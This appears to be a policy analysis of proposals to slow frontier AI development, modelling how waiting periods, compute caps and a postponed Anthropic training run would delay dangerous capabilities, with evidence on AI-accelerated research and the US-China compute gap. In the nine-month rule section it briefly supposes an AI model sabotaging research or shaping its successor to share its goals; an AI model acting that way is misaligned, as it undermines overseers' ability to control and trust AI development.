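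He proposed that the law require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", which a qualified agency could later extend substantially. The wait, which he compared to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors.

Amodei also wanted regulators to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He preferred this to compute caps but proposed no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet estimate how much time they would add.

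### Two projections from one model

Lifland (2026) published projections for all three measures the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A day later, Gould and Bostock (2026) published projections for the two waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is a later milestone than the two Lifland used.

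| Restriction | Delay to SAR (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months for 60–90 days | 126 days |

For the postponed training run, Lifland projected that dangerous capabilities would arrive only 2 to 3 days later.

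The projections for the waiting periods are consistent, with later milestones delayed more. But both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the model overestimates how much AI speeds up research, for example, both sets of projected delays are too long. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. The 126-day figure is surely no more certain, although it looks more exact.

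Gould and Bostock compare their result of 126 days, about a third of a year, with Amodei's goal. In September he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two", as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

In the simulations, each day of a 60-day wait adds 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the delay added per day seems to fall as the wait grows, from 2.6 days for a 14-day wait to 2.1 for a 60-day wait. Amodei's proposal would let the agency lengthen the wait, and Lifland recommends more than 90 days.

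### Why a wait can add more than its own length

A waiting period slows research somewhat for as long as the rule is in force. The loss at any moment is small, because the company can use the best model that has already completed its wait, but the losses accumulate. By comparison, a rule that stopped all research once for 60 days would add about 60 days.

At METR's 131-day doubling time, a model 14 days older than the newest one would have a time horizon about 7% shorter, and a model 60 days older would have one about 27% shorter.

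The effect on the research itself depends on how quickly AI help is improving. As a much simpler illustration than the AI Futures Model, suppose that AI help doubles the pace of research every 6 months, and that a rule makes a company use models that are 2 months older. Two months is a third of a doubling, so the company works at 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, of its normal pace. Research that would have taken 12 months takes 12 / 0.79, or about 15 months, which means the 2-month wait adds about 3 months.

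This slightly overstates the delay. A slowed company makes less progress in two months, so its two-month-old models are not as far behind its newest ones. If the slowdown factor is N, two months of work under the rule produce only 2/N months' worth of normal progress. The general relationship is

N = 2^(wait / (doubling time × N))

With a two-month wait and a six-month doubling time, N is 1.21, and the 12-month stretch takes 14.5 months. The same formula gives slowdown factors for other cases, once the company has settled into its new pace:

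| Wait | AI help doubles the pace every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 2 months | 1.11 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| 3 months | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| 9 months | 1.44 | 1.79 | 2.39 |

The delay also depends on how much work remains. At a factor of 1.21, a milestone six months away is delayed by 1.3 months, which is less than the wait, and one 24 months away is delayed by five months. This helps explain why Lifland's delays to SAR are about as long as the waits, while his delays to TED-AI are longer. Also, a company relies on AI for all of its research only after reaching SAR, so using older models slows it down more from then on.

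*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which provides a rough check on the six-month doubling time. If the pace rose smoothly from its old level and averaged twice that level over the year from October 2025, it doubled about every six and a half months. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace gives doubling times of about 4 to 16 months. If the pace instead jumped once and then stayed level, which would also fit the same average, using slightly older models would set the company back much less than the table suggests.

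The illustration treats AI help as the only thing that changes the pace, but the number of chips grows too, and researchers with better models may still have to wait for experiments to finish. Both would reduce the delay. The illustration also assumes that without the rule, a company would use each new model for research on the day it finished training. A 14-day wait would not delay a company that already tested new models for two weeks before using them.

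### Why a postponed run adds so little

Anthropic postponed one pretraining run but did not stop its other research. Until the run starts, the company can use the chips reserved for it for other work. When pretraining begins in January, it can use algorithms that were not ready in November.

If Anthropic's overall progress were 5% to 7% slower for six weeks, the company would lose 2 to 3 days. This one-time loss would push its later schedule back by a few days, whereas a waiting period keeps slowing the company until it reaches the milestone. Lifland therefore considers the postponed run less important than the 14-day wait would be if Anthropic kept that wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

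Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect of the postponement. One likely reason is that the model treats development as one continuous run. In practice, later stages of training build on each new pretrained model, and if they have to wait for it, some of their progress is delayed too. Even so, Lifland's projected delay would have to be many times longer to reach six weeks.

The projection also leaves out Anthropic's transfer of staff. Diario TI reported that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others would follow, including leaders of capabilities research. Losing them could slow capabilities research more than postponing the run does, though some of their new work might also improve capabilities.

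The effect would be larger if a company stopped more of its work. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It is hard to estimate the delay from the length of such a pause without knowing how the company used its researchers and chips in the meantime.

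Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" because he was comparing it with AI companies' leads over their rivals, rather than with the delay of 2 to 3 days. He said American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

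He had reasoned similarly in October about Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, he said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. If Anthropic's next model comes out six weeks late, a rival may have the best product on the market for those six weeks, and Anthropic may lose customers. That hurts the company, but it is separate from how much later dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic might reach a dangerous capability only a few days late, and if a rival gets there first, Anthropic's delay gives the world no extra time.

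The lead over China also limits how long a national waiting period could last. In his September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei argued that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. Lifland's delay of 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI would fit within the six to seven month lead that ChinaTalk estimates, with only 1 to 3.5 months to spare.

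### What the projections assume

Lifland's projection for the 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. Tech Trenches pointed out that Amodei's speed limit had no bill text or sponsor at the end of November.

A rule's start date matters because the milestones may be close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate, but would be surprised if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. In the illustration with a two-month wait, a rule that started halfway through the 12-month stretch would add 1.3 months instead of 2.5. If AI sped up research more towards the end of the stretch, starting halfway through would lose less than half of the added time, because the wait has the most effect near the end.

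Lifland also assumes that every incremental improvement has to wait. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could use smaller improvements immediately. Suppose a model one month of progress ahead of the newest model that has completed its wait does not count as significantly more capable. A company could then always use a model that far ahead, and a two-month wait would work like a one-month wait, roughly halving the delay.

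A company could also try to release improvements in small steps, each too minor to trigger the rule. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a design that would make this difficult. It applies to checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training:

1. The developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights, so the developer can't swap in a different model later.
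2. For a fixed number of days, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
3. Once any checkpoint in a family of models is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, the rule covers the whole family.
4. The developer may continue to train the checkpoint's weights during the wait.

Because the rule compares each checkpoint with the last model that waited, a series of small steps eventually triggers it. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption for a model family would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

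annawang considered also blocking further training during the wait, but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and algorithms would improve while training stood still, creating an overhang. The same improvement in algorithms is part of the reason why a postponed run adds so little.

All the projections assume that companies comply. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the original date of Anthropic's pretraining run or the 14-day wait. Anthropic had told investors in October that it was delaying a run by "more than a month", and Tech Trenches accepts that this probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days or records which jobs use the new model. Anthropic itself also decides which work counts as safety research. The evaluators now embedded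 in the company could in principle check both.

The exemption for safety research could weaken the rule even if everyone is honest, because some of the safety work a new model does during its wait may later help build more capable models.

The projections assume that research continues on older models. If a company relied on its newest model for some task that no earlier one could do, that work would have to stop until the wait ended. The delay would then be longer than if the pace declined smoothly. This is more likely if new models bring sudden jumps in ability.

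### A nine-month rule

In the summer, the AI Futures Project suggested a rule on older models that amounts to a much longer wait of perhaps nine months. At METR's doubling time, nine-month-old models would have less than a quarter of the time horizon of the newest ones.

The rule slows development more when progress is fast, because nine months then represents a larger gap in capability. In the table above, the nine-month wait has a slowdown factor of 1.4 if AI help doubles the pace of research every year, and 2.4 if it does so every three months. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, since it considers fast progress more dangerous. It also hopes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule, because they would expect it to slow development only slightly.

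A cap on the share of chips used for research has a more constant effect. By the formula in the previous section, a 15% cap has a slowdown factor of about 3. In the simple illustration, a nine-month wait has the same effect if AI help doubles the pace of research about every two months. The wait slows development more than the cap only if the pace doubles faster than that. The two formulas simplify different things, so the two-month figure is only approximate, but it fits what elifland and romeo expect, which is that a cap works sooner and a waiting period works better in the long run.

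The nine-month rule could also reduce risk in ways other than delaying dangerous capabilities. An AI model that would sabotage research, or shape its successor to share its goals, would have no opportunity to do so for nine months. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, whereas now they can use a model internally before outsiders know what it can do.

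Enforcing the rule would require auditors to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Another version would set a maximum score on a capability index for models used in research. This would tie the limit to what models can do instead of when they finished training. If the maximum stayed fixed, though, AI help would stop improving once models reached it. The group thinks a single country could adopt a fixed maximum only if that maximum were fairly high.

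## Evidence on how AI research responds to computing power and AI help

The simulated delays depend heavily on how much AI research slows down when it has less computing power for experiments, which matters most for compute caps. They also depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up research and how quickly that speedup is growing, which matters most for waiting periods. The evidence on both effects is thin, because AI companies keep the best data private and nobody has run a controlled experiment on a whole company.

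### Asking researchers how they would cope with fewer chips

The AI Futures Project got its elasticity (ε in the slowdown formula, 0.5 in most of the examples above) by polling AI researchers. Researchers are a sensible group to ask because they know which experiments they would drop first. But few have ever had their chips cut by 90%, and they may underestimate how well they could adapt if the cut lasted for years.

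Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, arrived at a similar value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites his rough formula:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means the amount of work researchers get done, including any help from AI. Tripling a company's compute makes research about 1.6 times as fast, and cutting it to a tenth slows research to 35% of its original speed.

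As a rough check, OpenAI asked its researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If each loss is as bad as losing the agents, the two losses are equally bad, so 0.7^a = 0.6^b, where *a* is the exponent on compute and *b* the exponent on labour. That makes *a* about 1.4 times *b*. If the exponents add up to 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, they are 0.59 for compute and 0.41 for labour.

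These answers suggest that research depends somewhat more on compute than Greenblatt thinks. But the questions were hypothetical and covered only three months, which gives a team little time to reorganise, so the answers probably overstate the effect of a longer cut in compute.

Whether ε is 0.45 or 0.59 matters only moderately for a cap. If β is 1 and the cap leaves 15% of compute for capabilities R&D, the slowdown factor is 2.9 with the lower ε and 3.2 with the higher one. A milestone six months away at full speed would be delayed by 11 or 13 months, respectively.

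### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula keeps the exponents fixed however much labour a company has, which may be wrong once AI supplies most of the labour. The formula implies an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, where elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, labour and chips are substitutes, so plentiful labour makes up for scarce chips. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. At zero, research needs them in fixed proportions.

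In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily computing power can replace researchers. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If computing power can easily replace researchers, companies should have shifted strongly towards it as its relative price fell. The size of the shift gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means the two are good substitutes.

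Whitfill and Wu then assumed that only the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models matters. Those models grew so quickly that such experiments became more expensive even as chips got cheaper. On this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of about zero.

Four companies over eleven years provide few data points, and outsiders have to estimate much of what the companies spent. Companies may also have bought chips because investors gave them more money, regardless of the relative price. More seriously, changing an assumption about experiments reverses the answer, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

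A cap would reduce research effort by very different amounts under the two estimates. The table shows how much effort would remain under the same 15% cap, which cuts R&D compute 4.3-fold. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that the cap does not reduce labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort left with today's labour | Effort left after AI multiplies labour tenfold |
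|---|---|---|
| 2.6 (substitutes) | 57% | 82% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 23% | 23% |

If labour can replace compute, the cap affects research less as AI labour becomes more abundant. If it cannot, research effort falls by the same proportion as the number of chips. In every case, the cap also slows the training of new models.

Tom Davidson, whose Full Takeoff Model also simulates AI progress, asked in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from improving its own software faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. The case for a bottleneck starts from economists' estimates of how easily labour and capital can replace each other in ordinary production. If the two inputs have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, which is typical of those estimates, even unlimited labour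 could make research only 5.7 times as fast.

Davidson doubted that such estimates apply to AI research. Economists measure substitution over fairly small changes in inputs, and nobody knows whether the same value holds when labour grows a thousandfold. Large numbers of skilled AI researchers could also choose experiments better, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones. As algorithms improve, the same chips can run more experiments at a given level of capability.

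He argued from history against the version in which only near-frontier experiments count. The largest training runs have grown faster than companies' total computing power, so companies can run fewer experiments of that size than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. He therefore thought the elasticity was probably closer to 1. The limit is very sensitive to this value. At an elasticity of 0.83, unlimited labour could make research 32 times as fast, so compute might not become a serious bottleneck until late in an intelligence explosion.

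If Davidson is right, dangerous capabilities arrive sooner without a restriction, and a cap on experiments alone adds less time. But AI systems that do research also need chips. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. If AI did all the research and ran on the capped chips, a cap would reduce both labour and experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, research would slow down in proportion to the cut, and the 15% cap would have a slowdown factor of 4.3 instead of 2.9. The true factor would be somewhat lower, because four times as many AI systems probably do less than four times as much useful research. A cap that covers these systems is still much harder to offset with extra labour than the table suggests.

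### Trials and surveys of AI help

The best-designed study of AI help is badly out of date. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese article about the trial, reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster. They took 19% longer with it, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster.

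METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and found a small speed-up, which Lifland and colleagues put at between 1.04 and 1.2 times. But METR (2026) called the new data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those are probably the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

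A randomised trial like this may no longer be possible, because the people who rely most on AI will not give it up. Surveys are easier to run, but the 2025 trial showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity. In February 2026, the median estimate from Anthropic's staff was that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For Mythos Preview, a later model, the average estimate was four times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubted that the gains were this large and thought AI help was probably too small to explain why Mythos was so much better than its predecessors. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

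If employees always overstate their gains by about the same amount, the trend in their answers is still roughly right even though the level is wrong. Lifland and colleagues note that self-reported coding uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo estimates slower growth, with the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubling every five months, to allow for Mythos being ahead of the long-run trend and for other researchers' more cautious impressions.

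The effect of a waiting period depends more on this growth than on the level of AI help. Suppose that researchers are twice as productive with the newest model and that the gain doubles every five months. With a model two months older, they would be 1.76 times as productive, so they would get 12% less done. If the newest model instead made them ten times as productive, they would get 22% less done with the older one.

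These losses are smaller if research depends heavily on compute. With Greenblatt's exponents, research slows by only 7% in the first case and 13% in the second, because researchers with worse assistants still have all their chips. Evidence that research depends heavily on compute therefore increases the estimated delay from a cap and reduces the estimated delay from a waiting period.

### From lines of code to research

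Anthropic (2026) reported in June that its typical engineer was merging 8 times as much code a day as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity.

Kwa calculated how much more research gets done when researchers produce eight times as much code. The calculation assumes that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work have an elasticity of substitution of 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83. For elasticities from 0.5 to 2, the factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91. The elasticity also affects how much AI must have sped up coding to produce that much code. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster, so the speed-up must be much more than eightfold. If it is a good substitute, they spend more time coding,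 and a smaller speed-up is enough.

The line count is less reliable than the economics. AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code, which would lower the range to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code for the same purpose. In METR's 2025 trial, tasks had 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when developers could use AI. Correcting for a middle value in that range lowers the gain to about 2. Researchers may also write code they hardly need because it has become easy or fun. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

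In Greenblatt's formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. This is why Anthropic could say in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's pace, even though its researchers felt that AI had far more than doubled their productivity.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR later measured Anthropic's pace more directly. Its staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

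METR's excerpts in a post by thezvi list what Anthropic provided:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- historical data on the efficiency of algorithms and on training compute
- staff numbers, and records of who had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents, amounts of code and internal surveys
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics

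Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Two of its researchers met frequently with METR's team, and METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring its acceleration.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that three of those models finished training between July and October.

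METR's overall estimate is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the index may be misleading. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may be improving unusually fast, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI rather than to faster growth in training compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated AI's share at about 80%, a figure METR considered very uncertain. Staff said that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it made few contributions entirely by itself. In informal polls, they estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which METR treated as very weak evidence.

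Progress can also speed up because of a new kind of training, without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found that three best fitted a pair of straight trends, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and a slower one for older models. On those three, progress was two to three times as fast for the reasoning models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The new training is a less convincing explanation for what METR saw, since reasoning models had already existed for a year by October 2025. METR itself thought that causes other than AI help had played a large part in late 2025.

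The result is more believable because, according to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Thezvi also reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has raised the pace about 1.8-fold. In Greenblatt's formula, that requires researchers to be 2.9 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's first estimate. If they really were 12 times as productive, the formula would give almost 4 times the old pace. Either the staff exaggerate, or labour matters much less than Greenblatt thinks. For a twelvefold gain in productivity to raise the pace only 1.8-fold, the exponent on labour would have to be 0.24. The exponent on compute would then be 0.76, and the slowdown factor of a 15% cap would rise from 2.9 to 3.6.

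That calculation attributes all progress to research. If half of it comes from larger training runs, which AI help does not directly speed up, METR's estimate would require researchers to be 5.7 times as productive. Either number is therefore hard to infer without knowing the other.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still disclose what it had been able to see and which conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgment about the redacted material itself. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote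 that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

The redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is especially relevant to estimating the effect of a cap. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, ideas, training compute or experiment compute would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it had little confidence in this conclusion. Even if the conclusion is correct, it applies to a company whose stock of chips keeps growing, and does not show how well that company would manage if a law took most of its chips away.

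METR's estimate implies a longer delay from a waiting period, because a company that gets much of its speed from AI loses more by using old models. But it also implies that the company reaches the milestone sooner, which leaves less time for any restriction to slow it down.

### Google DeepMind's different result

In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work but humans remained involved. The assessment drew on internal records and a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists.

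A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes that people delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people still contributed to the other 88% or so. It also reports that Argon, the company's new model, solved about half the problems in an internal test of research skills, and that people still chose the research directions, designed experiments and worked out why training runs had failed.

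DeepMind also tracks its progress with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points per month before April 2026 and by 0.118 per month afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

These numbers are closer to METR's than the two headlines suggest. The index rose 1.3 times as fast after April, which is the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. Six months of data may be too little to distinguish a modest acceleration from chance. The difference between the companies may also be real, since Anthropic's staff may use AI more heavily or have better coding models.

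DeepMind's leaders have since sounded more confident. At the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had helped speed up the company's model development, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). He did not say by how much, as unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) points out. AI help may have grown since October, but executives have commercial reasons to describe their models as self-improving. The October measurements are better evidence for now.

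If AI has made DeepMind's pace 1.3 times as fast and the gain doubles every five months, a two-month waiting period would slow the company by about 6%. Anthropic, with a 1.8-fold gain, would slow by 11%. The same law could therefore slow the company that relies most on AI nearly twice as much. If DeepMind's acceleration was due only to chance, a waiting period would hardly slow it at first.

### Whether AI progress can sustain itself

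AI can greatly speed up research without starting a runaway process. In an essay on the blog Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the feedback loop, in which better AI helps build even better AI, would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly and eventually do research autonomously, but with diminishing returns at each step.

One way to understand the estimate is to suppose that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement *s* times as large. That improvement produces another in the same proportion, and so on, so the total is 1 + s + s² + …, or 1 / (1 − s), times the first improvement. The loop sustains itself only if *s* reaches 1. If the feedback must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, *s* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the feedback adds only 11% to 25% to each improvement.

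Naam's evidence includes how often AI still needs help. On research tasks at OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, AI succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. At Anthropic, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks, but did not complete any entirely by itself. Fully automated research would require AI to complete many such tasks in sequence over weeks or months.

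OpenAI's data end in July, and its agents had become much better at longer tasks by October. They still succeed at only 25% of tasks that involve writing the code that runs finished models, compared with 79% of those that involve monitoring training runs. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on the same kind of work and reached a very different conclusion from Naam's. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Todd expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and to have almost fully automated it by the end of that year.

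Naam could still be right despite METR's doubling, because chips, spending and staff are growing too, and growing inputs can speed up progress for years without a self-sustaining loop. But if METR is right that most of the acceleration comes from AI, a very weak loop is less plausible. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change his mind.

If Naam is right, dangerous milestones that require fully automated research are further away, and a cap has more time to take effect. A waiting period would add little time at first, since older models would be only slightly worse research assistants. If the loop is close to sustaining itself, a waiting period slows research much more each month, but fewer months remain to apply it.

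## Comparing developers with different access to chips and models

US export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad, have helped make advanced AI chips scarce in China. The effect on Chinese developers is roughly similar to taking away a fixed share of a leading AI company's chips, an experiment nobody has run. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the US and Dutch governments have kept the best chip-making machines out of China since 2019, and US rules have blocked sales of the fast memory that AI chips need since December 2024. The time lag between American and Chinese developers is therefore evidence of how much a chip shortage slows AI development, but it needs several corrections because the two groups also differ in other ways.

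### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

Other evaluators get similar results. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The American and British governments jointly judged Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to be about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

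The gap between developers changes with every release. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The gap also depends on whether it is measured in months or in points. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have lagged closed models by four months on average. The average score difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart. Using OpenAI's releases to convert points into time would double the lag.

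Release dates can also understate the true lead. ChinaTalk points out that American companies often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months for this, which makes the gap about nine months. Anthropic, for example, had its Mythos model in February 2026, announced it in April and held it back until June. IFP expects Chinese organisations to be able to deploy an equivalent widely by the end of the year. That would be a lag of ten months counted from February, eight from April or six from June.

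### What sixteen times the computing power is worth

IFP has also estimated how large the gap should be on the basis of computing power alone. As ChinaTalk reports the estimate, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even including what the Chinese rent abroad. Given how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP calculates that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so

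13 months / 4 doublings ≈ 3.3 months per doubling

On this estimate, a developer with half as much compute as its rivals would end up about three months behind them.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer. At the 14-fold annual growth in effective compute from an earlier example, a 16-fold increase takes 12.6 months. This assumes that the developer with fewer chips has algorithms as good as everyone else's, which is roughly true of a follower that can learn from unrestricted leaders. The assumption would fail if a law took chips away from every developer at once, because algorithms would then improve more slowly for all of them.

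The trend model of Whitfill and colleagues covers that second situation because, in it, a developer's software depends on the developer's own experiments. In that model, a permanent 16-fold cut in computing power delays the developer by the time it takes computing power to grow 16-fold. At fourfold growth a year, the delay is 24 months, or six months per doubling.

| Cut in compute | Lag if algorithms spread freely | Lag if the developer has to find its own |
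|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4.3-fold (a 15% cap on capabilities R&D) | 7 months | 13 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold (Chinese developers today) | 13 months | 24 months |

A developer would fall this far behind only gradually, over years with fewer chips. The lags would also shrink if progress sped up for everyone, because the same amount of progress would take less time.

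IFP's own report on automated AI research uses different inputs. It puts US compute at about 10 times China's and the US lead at about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add seven months to that lead. A total lead of 15 months for a tenfold compute advantage is 4.5 months per doubling. Even if the rest of the reasoning is right, the delay from halving a developer's compute is therefore somewhere between three and four and a half months.

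### What distillation wins back

Chinese developers are only about half as far behind as the 13 months their computing power would suggest. IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks reduces the lag by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares that to having four times as many chips. This is the same estimate in different units, since two doublings of chips are worth 6.5 months.

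Distillation saves so much computing power because the skills it copies take a lot of it to produce. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model trained this way has to find good solutions by trial and error, while a developer copying it can train a model on those solutions directly.

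IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed for a given score severalfold on a test of difficult science questions and by several orders of magnitude on a test of mathematics problems. This difference makes it hard to choose one number for general capability.

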